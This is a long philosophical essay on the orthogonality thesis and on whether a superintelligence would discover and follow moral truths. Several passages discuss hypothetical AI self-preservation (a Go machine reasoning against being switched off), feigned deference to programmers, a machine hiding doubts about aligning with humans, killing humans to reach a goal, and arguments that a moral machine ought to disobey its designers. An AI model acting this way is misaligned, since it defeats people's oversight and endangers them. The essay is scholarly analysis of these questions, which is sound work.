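Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on AI alignment, calls the claim about possibility the weak form and the claim about difficulty the strong form. It illustrates the strong form with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and we would still remember to eat. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should answer them at least as well.

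The comparison is convincing about planning, but the people in the example want the money, so they never have to keep caring about paperclips for their own sake. Arbital accepts that the strong form would be false if caring about paperclips in this way required a defect that also limited the machine's intelligence, such as an inability to realise how pointless paperclips are.

In the comments on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to readers who were 99% confident in the thesis. He thought that systems with complex goals might have to do slightly more work than systems with simple ones, or that systems whose only goal was to spread their own influence might have an advantage. To estimate the effect of a small handicap, he imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity that varied randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage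 would still win perhaps 48% of the time. He also thought that if the strong form of the thesis was false, the difficult goal was much more likely to be human values than paperclips, which would be bad news.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "strong" and "weak" differently. Their weak thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in some environment, and their strong thesis is that the two are compatible in every environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong thesis. A paperclip maximiser without rivals can keep its goal, but one that needs the trust of programmers who could switch it off might do better by visibly giving their wishes as much weight as paperclips. In a universe with thousands of equally powerful rivals, each machine might gradually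 change its goal to improve its dealings with the others, until they all have nearly the same goal.

Competition would then make the machines' values converge, without anyone needing to discover a moral truth. This depends on the machines being able to observe one another's goals at least partly, and the case for it so far consists of game theory and a fictional story.

Critics often complain that people defend the possibility version of the thesis and then draw conclusions that need the likelihood version. A sceptical commenter on Arbital's page wrote that the thesis can be "true-but-useless" when somebody is defending it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it in an argument. The essay *counting arguments and ai* finds the basic thesis roughly correct, but traces claims of inevitable doom to later interpretations of it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026)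 also accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce one.

Bostrom gave the complaint some basis. Despite his footnote about logical possibility, he wrote that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare or moral goodness. His thesis does not support this claim about difficulty. The claim is plausible if an engineer has to write the goal down, because "calculate pi" takes one line and nobody knows how to write down human welfare. It is much less obvious for a machine that picks up its goals while learning from human writing.

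Still, Bostrom did not use the thesis to predict what a superintelligence will want. He suggested looking at which goals its designers intend and are able to give it or, if it began as a copy of a human mind, at that mind. Even without knowing its final goal, he suggested, one could consider which means would serve almost any goal. Armstrong likewise wrote that the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Arbital uses the thesis to support the claims that people could build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

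On this reading, the thesis removes one reason for confidence, and any estimate of the danger has to rest on something else, such as evidence about how hard it is to give machines the goals we intend. The reply is fair to Bostrom and Armstrong, but it does not defend the argument that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad for people, which treats engineers as if they chose goals at random.

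The philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a very high likelihood of superintelligences being moral would fit the letter of the thesis but arguably not its spirit. He argues that undermining the thesis itself would require showing that an agent must have specific final goals before it can have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. In 2014, Danaher advised proceeding "as if" the thesis were true for the time being, because the objections to it are uncertain and the risks are large, and this is a reasonable policy for someone deciding how careful to be.

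### Who cited whom

The thesis looks like a descendant of Simon and Newell's view of reason, but neither Bostrom's paper nor Armstrong's cites them.

| Earlier work | Use in the 2012 and 2013 papers | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hume on reason and motivation | Bostrom discusses the theory and cites recent defenders; Armstrong cites the *Treatise* | Documented |
| Omohundro on AI drives | Both cite him | Documented |
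| Yudkowsky on anthropomorphism | Bostrom quotes his bug-eyed monster | Documented |
| Hutter's AIXI | Armstrong uses it as an ideal agent | Documented |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook | Bostrom cites it in a footnote on the value of information | Documented for that point only |
| Simon and Newell | None | Resemblance |

Bostrom also discusses Parfit, but as someone whose view of rationality might seem to undermine the thesis. Yudkowsky is probably Bostrom's closest predecessor. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, writes that Bostrom was the first to formalise the thesis, but that it appears more implicitly in Yudkowsky's 2008 work. Yudkowsky recalled reaching it through decision theory.

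Simon may have had some influence through textbooks. Russell developed his theory of limited agents partly in response to Simon, and his textbook with Norvig taught many researchers to think of AI as the design of rational agents. Armstrong describes an agent that maximises a utility function as "One classical picture of a rational agent" and gives no source, as one might expect for an idea that students learn from a textbook. But the utility function came from von Neumann and Morgenstern, not from Simon, who had rejected the assumption that rational agents maximise. Bostrom cites the textbook only once, for the formal result that extra information never has negative value to an ideal decision-maker.

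Simon's influence may also have come through Hutter, who with Legg had quoted Simon and Newell's description of intelligent behaviour. However, Armstrong takes AIXI from Hutter, and AIXI has none of the limits that made Simon's account of rationality distinctive. Armstrong's phrase about limited knowledge and resources is closer to Simon, but he cites a 2011 paper by the AI researcher Pei Wang for it. Bostrom's "means-ends reasoning" resembles the means-ends analysis in GPS, but this is weak evidence of a connection because philosophers use the same expression for ordinary practical reasoning.

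Simon and Newell could have influenced Bostrom even though he doesn't cite them, since writers seldom cite what they regard as common knowledge. But he could also have reached his thesis from Hume, economics and decision theory without reading either of them. Danaher, for example, compares Bostrom's idea of intelligence with the economists' idea of rationality, which doesn't judge a person's motives, and says that Bostrom adds great skill in getting what one wants.

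Later writers also tend to trace the thesis to Hume. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates it to Hume's remark about reason and the passions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom closer to Hume than to Parfit and the philosopher Peter Singer, who hope that moral insight might come from the capacity for instrumental reason. These comparisons are evidence of how people in the field understand the thesis, but only weak evidence of where Bostrom got it.

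Bostrom cites one of the early critics, Weizenbaum. The citation is to *Computer Power and Human Reason* for ELIZA, as an example of a very simple program that people credit with a mind. Bostrom does not mention the book's attack on instrumental reason.

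## Would a superintelligence discover and follow moral truths?

As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it. He later gave up this belief, but other people have defended it more carefully. The full argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
3. An agent that knows a moral truth has some motivation to act on it.
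4. That motivation outweighs whatever goals the agent had before.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence built to make paperclips would not kill people for raw materials once it understood that this is wrong. An opponent has to reject at least one premise, but moderate doubts about each are enough to make the conclusion improbable. Suppose a reader gives the premises probabilities of 0.65, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four are true is then about 0.1. The machine might still behave well for another reason, for example because its builders gave it good goals.

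In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the disagreement as one between Humean and Kantian views of machine values. On the Humean view, a system can value anything, however intelligent and rational it is. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, so a machine that designs a more intelligent successor may also make it more moral. The drawback for the builders, Chalmers pointed out, is that the successor might reject the values they gave the first machine.

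Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was unsure. He thought designs that keep goals separate from reasoning were certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but he did not find it obvious that all AIs would be designed this way. He also warned that Kant's "rationality" may have morality built in, in which case a machine could become much more intelligent without becoming more rational in Kant's sense.

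### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Given a choice between a mildly painful operation on Wednesday and an agonising one on Tuesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he is the one who will suffer. He has no false beliefs and has chosen the right means to what he wants, so his choice is not irrational on Hume's view.

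Parfit thought the man was irrational anyway, and many people agree. If they are right, a preference can be irrational even when it involves no mistake about means, and preferring paperclips to people might be irrational too. Bostrom can accept this, because the man may still be very good at planning.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man's planning is so good. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plot. Bostrom holds that agents normally have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals stable. Hortense seems to change hers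 twice a week, so Petersen concludes that she is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's standard.

Petersen is right about Hortense, but her trouble comes from the change in her preference, not from its arbitrariness. Imagine a machine that values every paperclip except those made on Tuesdays, and has this preference all week. It could do its maintenance on Tuesdays and never have to work against itself. Its preference is as arbitrary as Hortense's, yet it makes no mistake about means. Anyone who calls this machine irrational has to hold that reason can judge ends directly.

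Some realists do hold this, and they object that Bostrom protects his thesis by defining "intelligence" too narrowly. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, argues that telling better from worse is part of intelligence. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since people might well call the man with the Tuesday operation stupid. But under a wider definition, a brilliant planner that wanted only paperclips would be just as dangerous, even though it would no longer count as intelligent. To refute Bostrom, realists need to show that no agent could become a brilliant planner without also becoming a good judge of ends.

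### Are there moral truths?

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% anti-realism. Realism is attractive partly because it makes sense of moral argument. People who disagreed about slavery in 1800 thought that one side was right, and most people today think so too.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) applies the philosopher J. L. Mackie's argument against moral realism to machines. Mackie thought objective moral properties would be "queer", because they would be unlike anything else in nature. They would have to motivate whoever perceived them, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. He concluded that no such properties exist, and that all moral statements are therefore false.

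Some realists reply that moral facts are natural facts, for instance about what allows people to live well together. This makes moral facts easier to believe in, and a machine could investigate them with ordinary methods. But a machine could learn what makes people flourish, just as it could learn what makes tomatoes grow, without being inclined to help people. So this answer to Mackie can make the first premise more plausible but the third less plausible.

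### Would intelligence find them?

If there are moral truths, it seems reasonable to expect a superintelligence to be better than people at finding them. Lu lists some human weaknesses that it might avoid: the wording of a question sways people's moral judgements, people resist changing their moral views, and they cannot work through the consequences of many ethical theories at once. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares ethics with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who all prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, she writes, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them.

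Dung summarises historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that intelligence brings moral insight. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the German population. This evidence is weak, because the regime began dismissing Jewish professors in 1933. Many of the scientists who left therefore had little choice, and they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them. And two winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters of Hitler.

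A more basic objection comes from evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children's survival left more descendants than parents who didn't, which helps to explain why almost everyone now thinks that parents should look after their children. The realist has to say how this process relates to moral truths that hold independently of what anyone values, and Street argues that neither possible answer works:

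- If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if natural selection had given people mostly true moral beliefs. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
- If natural selection favoured people because they could perceive moral truths, the realist is making a scientific claim, and it has a better rival. Caring for children helps genes to spread whether or not it is morally right, so biologists can explain the attitude without mentioning moral truth.

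Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that moral truth depends in some way on what people value. A realist could still hold that moral truths exist but admit that people have no reliable way of finding them.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that natural selection does not explain every moral belief equally well. They draw on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it rational both to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's good impartially. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) explains that this conflict kept Sidgwick from concluding that reason gives only one answer about what to do. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) uses Street's own argument to resolve the conflict. Natural selection easily explains why people put themselves and their families first, but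 it is unlikely to have favoured people who cared as much about distant strangers as about their own children. If people nevertheless see that a stranger's good matters just as much, they probably see it by reasoning. The evolutionary argument therefore undermines the case for selfishness but not the case for impartiality.

This would be good news about machines, since a superintelligence could also reason its way to impartiality. But impartiality only means counting everyone's good equally, and an agent also needs to know what is good. The belief that suffering is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, because animals that didn't mind injury died young. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the preference for one's own family, it seems to discredit this belief too.

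One plausible reply is that people know suffering is bad from how it feels, however evolution shaped their moral beliefs. But a machine without feelings could not learn this in the same way. A parent might also claim to know just as directly that their own child matters more to them than a stranger's, which would restore the partiality that the argument was supposed to remove.

A machine that learns from human writing starts with opinions that natural selection helped to shape, and one that learns from rewards starts with whatever its trainers chose to reward. Street's challenge applies to these starting points too, although a machine might avoid some human biases because it has no genes to pass on. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such challenges make the problem of aligning machines harder to state and to solve.

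Greater intelligence would help a machine find contradictions in its starting points, but removing them would not necessarily lead it to the truth, because a set of values can be consistent and terrible. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

*Societal and technological progress* (2025) uses the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the opposing assumption that agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and no bias or coercion, will reach the same correct beliefs, values or plans. The paper compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can accept or replace and get a consistent geometry either way. The comparison is fair for values, since nobody has shown that ideal reasoners would agree on them, but it is less convincing for ordinary facts such as the boiling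 point of water, which agents who disagree can measure.

A commenter on the forum post *If moral realism is true* sensibly suggests that a superintelligence may be more likely than people to find moral facts but would not necessarily find them.

### Knowing without caring

Philosophers use "amoralist" for someone who understands morality very well in theory but is entirely unmoved by it. An amoralist might teach ethics and give excellent advice about a friend's dilemma, but feel no reluctance to cheat that friend. Psychopaths may be real examples. If amoralists are possible, a machine could presumably be one.

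Motivational internalists deny that amoralists are possible. They would say that the ethics teacher does not sincerely judge cheating to be wrong. He may mean only that other people call it wrong, or he may not fully understand the word. Internalism seems to give the realist what the argument needs, because a superintelligence that knew cheating was wrong would have to be at least somewhat reluctant to cheat.

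Dung argues that internalism gives no such guarantee, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how clever agents will behave. An internalist can accept that a superintelligence might write brilliant papers on ethics, state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist will add only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

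The realist could reply that such a machine lacks moral knowledge, whereas a superintelligence would by assumption have it. But this reply uses "knowledge" in two senses. If knowing that killing is wrong means being able to answer any question about the ethics of killing, high intelligence might well guarantee that knowledge, but the machine might not care. If it also means being somewhat reluctant to kill, then every agent with moral knowledge is motivated, but intelligence may not be enough to produce such knowledge. To conclude that a superintelligence would follow moral truths, the realist has to show that one kind of knowledge both comes with intelligence and motivates the agent who has it.

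Evidence about psychopaths does not clearly favour either side. Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton takes cognitive deficits in psychopaths as a sign that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. If so, psychopaths may not understand morality well enough to count as amoralists. A psychopath who could describe exactly what he was doing to his victims, and why they and everyone else condemned it, would be a better example. But he would show only that a human being can understand morality without caring about it, not how often this would happen in machines.

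Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither. In the 2020 survey, 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected or leaned against it. If their answers on internalism and realism were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would favour both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism.

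### How strong would the motivation be?

Even if strong internalism is true, a moral belief guarantees only some motivation to act on it. Suppose a paperclip maker cares slightly about people and would give up to 10 tonnes of paperclips to avoid destroying a town. If it could spare the town by moving a planned factory and losing 2 tonnes, it would move the factory. If the town stood on ore that would make 1,000 tonnes, it would dig up the town. A weak moral motive could still make a great difference to people, but only when sparing them required giving up little else.

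A realist can get a stronger result by saying that the important truths are about what an agent has most reason to do, all things considered. Someone who sees that she has most reason to leave the town alone has already taken the paperclips into account. If she destroys it anyway, she shows the same kind of weakness as people who smoke when they believe they should stop. Lu suggests that a superintelligence could avoid such weakness by building its moral reasoning into a single utility function that governs all its decisions. But a machine could also give itself a utility function that values only paperclips, and then no moral feeling would distract it from making them.

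Sekatskaya, who is sympathetic to moral realism, stresses that recognising an obligation differs from being forced to meet it. A free agent can break a moral law, unlike a law of physics, and she thinks people deserve praise and blame only because they have this freedom. On her account, a machine that discovered moral truths would have a binding reason to behave well but could still behave badly.

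Dung adds that a paperclip maker would normally have reason to reject morality as a goal because adopting it would probably lead to fewer paperclips, just as Omohundro's chess robot had reason to reject checkers.

Dung's argument gives good reason to think that an agent of the kind Hume described, which can be moved only by the goals it already has, would keep its goal. But it gives little reason to think that every superintelligence would be that kind of agent. Many realists deny that agents are limited in this way. If a newly discovered truth can motivate an agent directly, the paperclip maker may change its goal without first asking whether the change serves paperclips.

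People do seem to change their final goals, and Dung offers two replies. The first is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they don't revise. But hunger strikers show that people can at least act against such a drive for the sake of something else, and it is odd to deny that a political cause can be a final goal. Dung's second, more cautious reply is that machines may differ from people, so intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they are not in us.

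Sekatskaya uses a thought experiment to explain how an intelligent machine might keep good values once it had them. Someone offers you a "Psychopathy Pill" that will make you stop caring about babies, and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. You would refuse it even for a reward, because you care about babies now. She thinks a superintelligence could refuse to delete its concern for people for the same reason, provided it really identified with that concern and people treated it as an agent with rights. The example is persuasive, but the same reasoning applies to bad values, since a machine that cared only about paperclips would refuse a pill that gave it a conscience.

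### Petersen's machine that has to learn its goal

Petersen tries to reach the optimistic conclusion without assuming that moral beliefs motivate by themselves. He starts by observing that even "maximise paperclips" is not a complete goal. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. It also leaves open whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody will ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

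This raises a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine adjusts its goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the adjustment is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the machine can try to make all its beliefs and goals fit together. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal. People may do something similar, as when Scrooge, in Dickens's story, comes to care more about company than money.

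The rest of the argument extends this reasoning from the machine to other people:

1. A coherent agent plans together with its future selves, which Hortense fails to do.
2. Software can copy and alter itself easily, so the machine will find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goal.
3. The same relation runs backwards. The machine inherited its goal from its designers, so what they wanted helps to settle what its goal is. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
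4. The designers' goals in turn connect with those of other people, again without a sharp line. The machine ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing so may simply be ethical reasoning.

Petersen explains well why a vague goal might lead a machine to consider its designers' intentions. The later steps are weaker. Two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. And knowing where a goal came from is different from sharing the purpose behind it. Many children know what their parents hoped for and want something else. Similarly, a machine might use its designers' intentions only to settle what counts as a paperclip.

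Petersen also admits that his argument does not cover simple goals. If someone could specify one paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, a machine might maximise copies of it without having to learn anything about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30% and agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

### Realism and orthogonality

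People sometimes treat the orthogonality thesis as a consequence of anti-realism, and realism as its refutation. But either view about moral truth is compatible with either view about intelligence and goals:

| | Great intelligence leaves goals open | Great intelligence restricts goals |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | A machine knows that killing is wrong and does not care | Any machine clever enough to know that killing is wrong stops wanting to kill |
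| There are no moral truths | A machine can want anything, and no goal is mistaken | Something other than moral truth pushes all capable machines towards similar goals |

Sekatskaya describes one way machines could come to share values even if there are no independent moral truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both swim, and intelligent social beings may adopt similar rules because they all need to cooperate. For instance, groups whose members freely kill one another tend to die out. She recognises that a superintelligence might stop needing people and then stop caring about them. Still, this process could in principle limit what capable agents want, so disproving moral realism would not prove Bostrom's thesis.

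A designer can also rely on moral realism without believing that moral knowledge motivates. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* imagines that a superintelligence arrives in the 1800s and people align it with their values, so it permits slavery. If they had given it the final goal of finding out what is just and acting on it, better reasoning might have led it to oppose slavery, provided there are truths about justice that a machine can discover. The designer supplies the motivation in this case, so the design is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, and another designer could give an equally intelligent machine the goal of making paperclips.

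### A morality that does not favour people

Even if all four premises are true, people might not like the result. The impartial benevolence that de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend gives no special weight to human beings. If the electricity and land that support one person could support a thousand equally happy digital minds, a machine impartially maximizing happiness would have a strong reason to replace the person. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and that in that case we probably ought not to resist.

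Not every moral theory has this consequence. Many people believe in rights that forbid killing someone to make room for others, however happy the others would be. If those people are right, a machine that found the truth would leave us alone. But the reason to trust a superintelligence's moral judgement is that it might know better than we do, so we can't assume it will conclude that we have such rights.

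Lu thinks a superintelligence's ethics could become alien to people, with aims such as exploring the universe or stabilising the galaxy, and that its reasoning might be too abstract for anyone to follow. Sekatskaya argues that if designers give a moral machine a list of values and it discovers that the list is wrong, it will have a duty to disobey them. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the worry that a machine might realise it should not be very confident that it ought to align with humans, and hide that realisation.

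Most people today would want the machine in the 1800s to disobey its designers about slavery, but a slave owner would have seen its disobedience as a malfunction. It could have tried to persuade him by showing that his beliefs about the people he owned were false and that he would never accept such treatment himself. People could check a machine's moral claims this way as long as they could follow its arguments. Otherwise, they would have no good way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth, made a mistake or was lying.

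## Can a general intelligence leave its goals unexamined?

A machine might give up a goal without discovering any moral truth, simply by thinking about the goal and losing interest in it. People do this with hobbies and careers. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do it too, and that the usual argument for existential risk from AI overlooks this. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

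1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow. The premise about control relies on general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities. The premise about goals, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, relies on instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a goal. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, they argue, the thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still revise its goals.

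Unlike Bostrom and Armstrong, they cite Simon, using his 1955 paper as a source for classical decision theory, although Simon described that theory mainly to criticise it. This mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because the house seller in Simon's paper doesn't examine his final goals either. They also quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who is puzzled that decision theorists have neglected the possibility of updating utilities instead of probabilities. An investor who loses money on a share normally lowers her estimate of its prospects, but nothing in the formal theory prevents her from deciding instead that she cares less about money.

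### The Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. Its only goal is to win. They list four thoughts that the argument for existential risk needs such a machine to have, and ten that the machine supposedly cannot have. These are some of them, slightly reworded:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly inaccessible |
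|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I cannot win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | World domination may cause suffering and violate people's rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances, so I should do it | Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal |

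An ordinary Go program considers only moves on the board. To plan a bank robbery, it would have to represent the board as part of a world that also contains opponents, money and electricity. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may widen the frame by remembering that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame far enough to plan a robbery would not also question whether winning matters.

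The argument for existential risk therefore faces a dilemma, because a machine that cannot leave the game is not much of a threat to humanity, and one that can should also be able to reflect on its goal. Müller and Cannon still expect that badly designed instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

Their examples of widening the frame support their case less than they seem to. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so she has only given up a subgoal, as GPS could. The adult at the chessboard already cared about the child before the game began. They also list the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, but Omohundro's money pump argument gives even a single-minded machine a reason to accept that.

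### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a strange goal, and say that all four conflict with how people actually behave. Häggström takes them in turn:

- It cannot reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because people can, and a superintelligence by definition has all their mental abilities.
- It can reflect but doesn't. He leaves this open. People find it useful to step back from their lives now and then, but whether a machine would do so may depend on its design.
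- It reflects but doesn't revise its goals. He expects this in nearly all cases.
- It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because in AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

He expects an AI to reflect on its goals without revising them, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot refused to value checkers. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would keep its present goal.

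The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so could not have been a paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. But this reasoning would also rule out every human change of heart. If a banker becomes a monk, one can always say that banking was only his provisional goal. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

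His argument about the two lists of thoughts is stronger. He points out that "accessible" can mean that the machine can consider whether a statement is true, or that it can also conclude that the statement is true. In the weaker sense, every thought on both lists is accessible to a superintelligence. In the stronger sense, greater intelligence can make a statement less accessible, because an intelligent agent avoids believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

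Häggström then claims that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for the Go machine, because for the machine "negative utility" means fewer wins. Müller and Cannon did not intend that meaning. But Häggström has a better answer, which replaces the phrase with a plain factual claim, for example that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could work out that this is true and still not act on it, because its goal is to win at Go.

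He also doubts that people's readiness to change their aims is a sign of intelligence. He thinks it may come from confusion about what their final goals are, if they have any, whereas the machine has no such confusion. His closest human comparison for the machine is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Confusion about final goals may explain some career changes, but it does not obviously explain Dreyfus's man in love, who seems to gain a new end rather than discover an old one.

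Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, because every part of it he can think of would serve some goal. But a mental ability can serve an agent's goals and also change them. Reading novels may help a student pass an exam and also change what she wants from life.

He allows one exception to his argument, which is that there might be moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He is sceptical of this, and says the possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%.

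### Being able to think about a goal and being moved to change it

Even in people, the ability to examine a goal does not guarantee that the goal will change. A meat-eater may be able to state the case for vegetarianism better than most vegetarians can and still eat meat.

This is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis against the charge that it uses the wrong kind of intelligence. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have. It does not rule out any thoughts, although Müller and Cannon take it to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. The Go machine could have all fourteen thoughts on the two lists and give weight only to those that help it win.

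Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They object that someone would have to show that a superintelligence without motivation is possible and that it would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation may still have other motivations, such as a strong desire to win at Go. They also say that anyone who argues for this possibility no longer needs the orthogonality thesis, but the argument is very close to what Bostrom believes.

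Häggström's argument also has a gap, because it covers only changes that an agent decides to make. A journalist who joins a sect to expose it might become a believer after a year of meetings, without ever choosing to. Similarly, if a machine's knowledge and motives depend on the same network of connections, thinking about ethics at length might shift its motives as a side effect. A machine that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent it, but would need to understand its own workings well enough to do so. The argument is therefore strongest for machines whose utility function is separate from their knowledge.

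Müller and Cannon give some reason to doubt that machines will keep whatever goals they start with, particularly if the machines' minds work like ours. But they have not shown that a superintelligent sand counter is impossible. They would need to show that reflection must eventually change the goals of any agent capable of it.

### Korsgaard on means and ends

A more radical objection is that instrumental reason makes no sense on its own. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless we are also required to have certain ends.

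Suppose Tom says he wants to write a novel, but he watches television every evening. The instrumental principle requires him to take the means to his end. If his end is whatever he actually pursues, then it is watching television, and he is pursuing it very well. On that reading nobody could ever violate the principle, so it could not guide anyone. If his end is the novel, he is violating the principle, but then somebody has to explain why he ought to do what he "really wants" instead of what he is pursuing. In Korsgaard's view, any such explanation goes beyond instrumental reason, because it relies on the claim that a certain end has authority over him.

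Her own explanation is Kantian. In the introduction to the book where her paper first appeared, Cullity and Gaut (1997) write that she takes an agent's ends to be what it wills. On her view, willing an end can give it authority if the agent has autonomy, the capacity to give a law to itself.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, replies on behalf of Hume's modern followers. He agrees that the instrumental principle would be empty if a person's ends were whatever she did. It would be like the order given by the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands the sun to set only when it is about to set anyway. He also shows that behaviour alone reveals little about a person's ends. A man at a spa pays a dollar each time to enter the jacuzzi, the sauna, the pool and then the jacuzzi again. He looks like the victim of a money pump, but he may just enjoy variety.

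Hubin defines ends as what a person values for its own sake. His example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by keeping the peace. Only standing up to her mother would work, so she is pursuing the wrong thing, given what she values. She can even have an instrumental reason to give up a final end. If a healthy relationship is unattainable, and wanting it uses up effort she needs for her other ends, she has a reason to try to stop wanting it.

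If nothing gives Amelia a reason to have her values, why should those values give her reasons to act? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a principle that only passes reasons from ends to means would leave us with no practical reasons, because there would be nothing to pass. Hubin answers by comparing final ends to the most basic rule of a legal system. A statute is legally valid if the legislature made it in accordance with more basic rules, but H. L. A. Hart argued that the most basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People just accept it, as they once accepted a metal bar in Paris as the standard for the metre. It made no sense to ask whether that bar was the right length. For Hubin, final ends are likewise facts about a person's psychology, and calling an action rationally advisable just means that it serves them.

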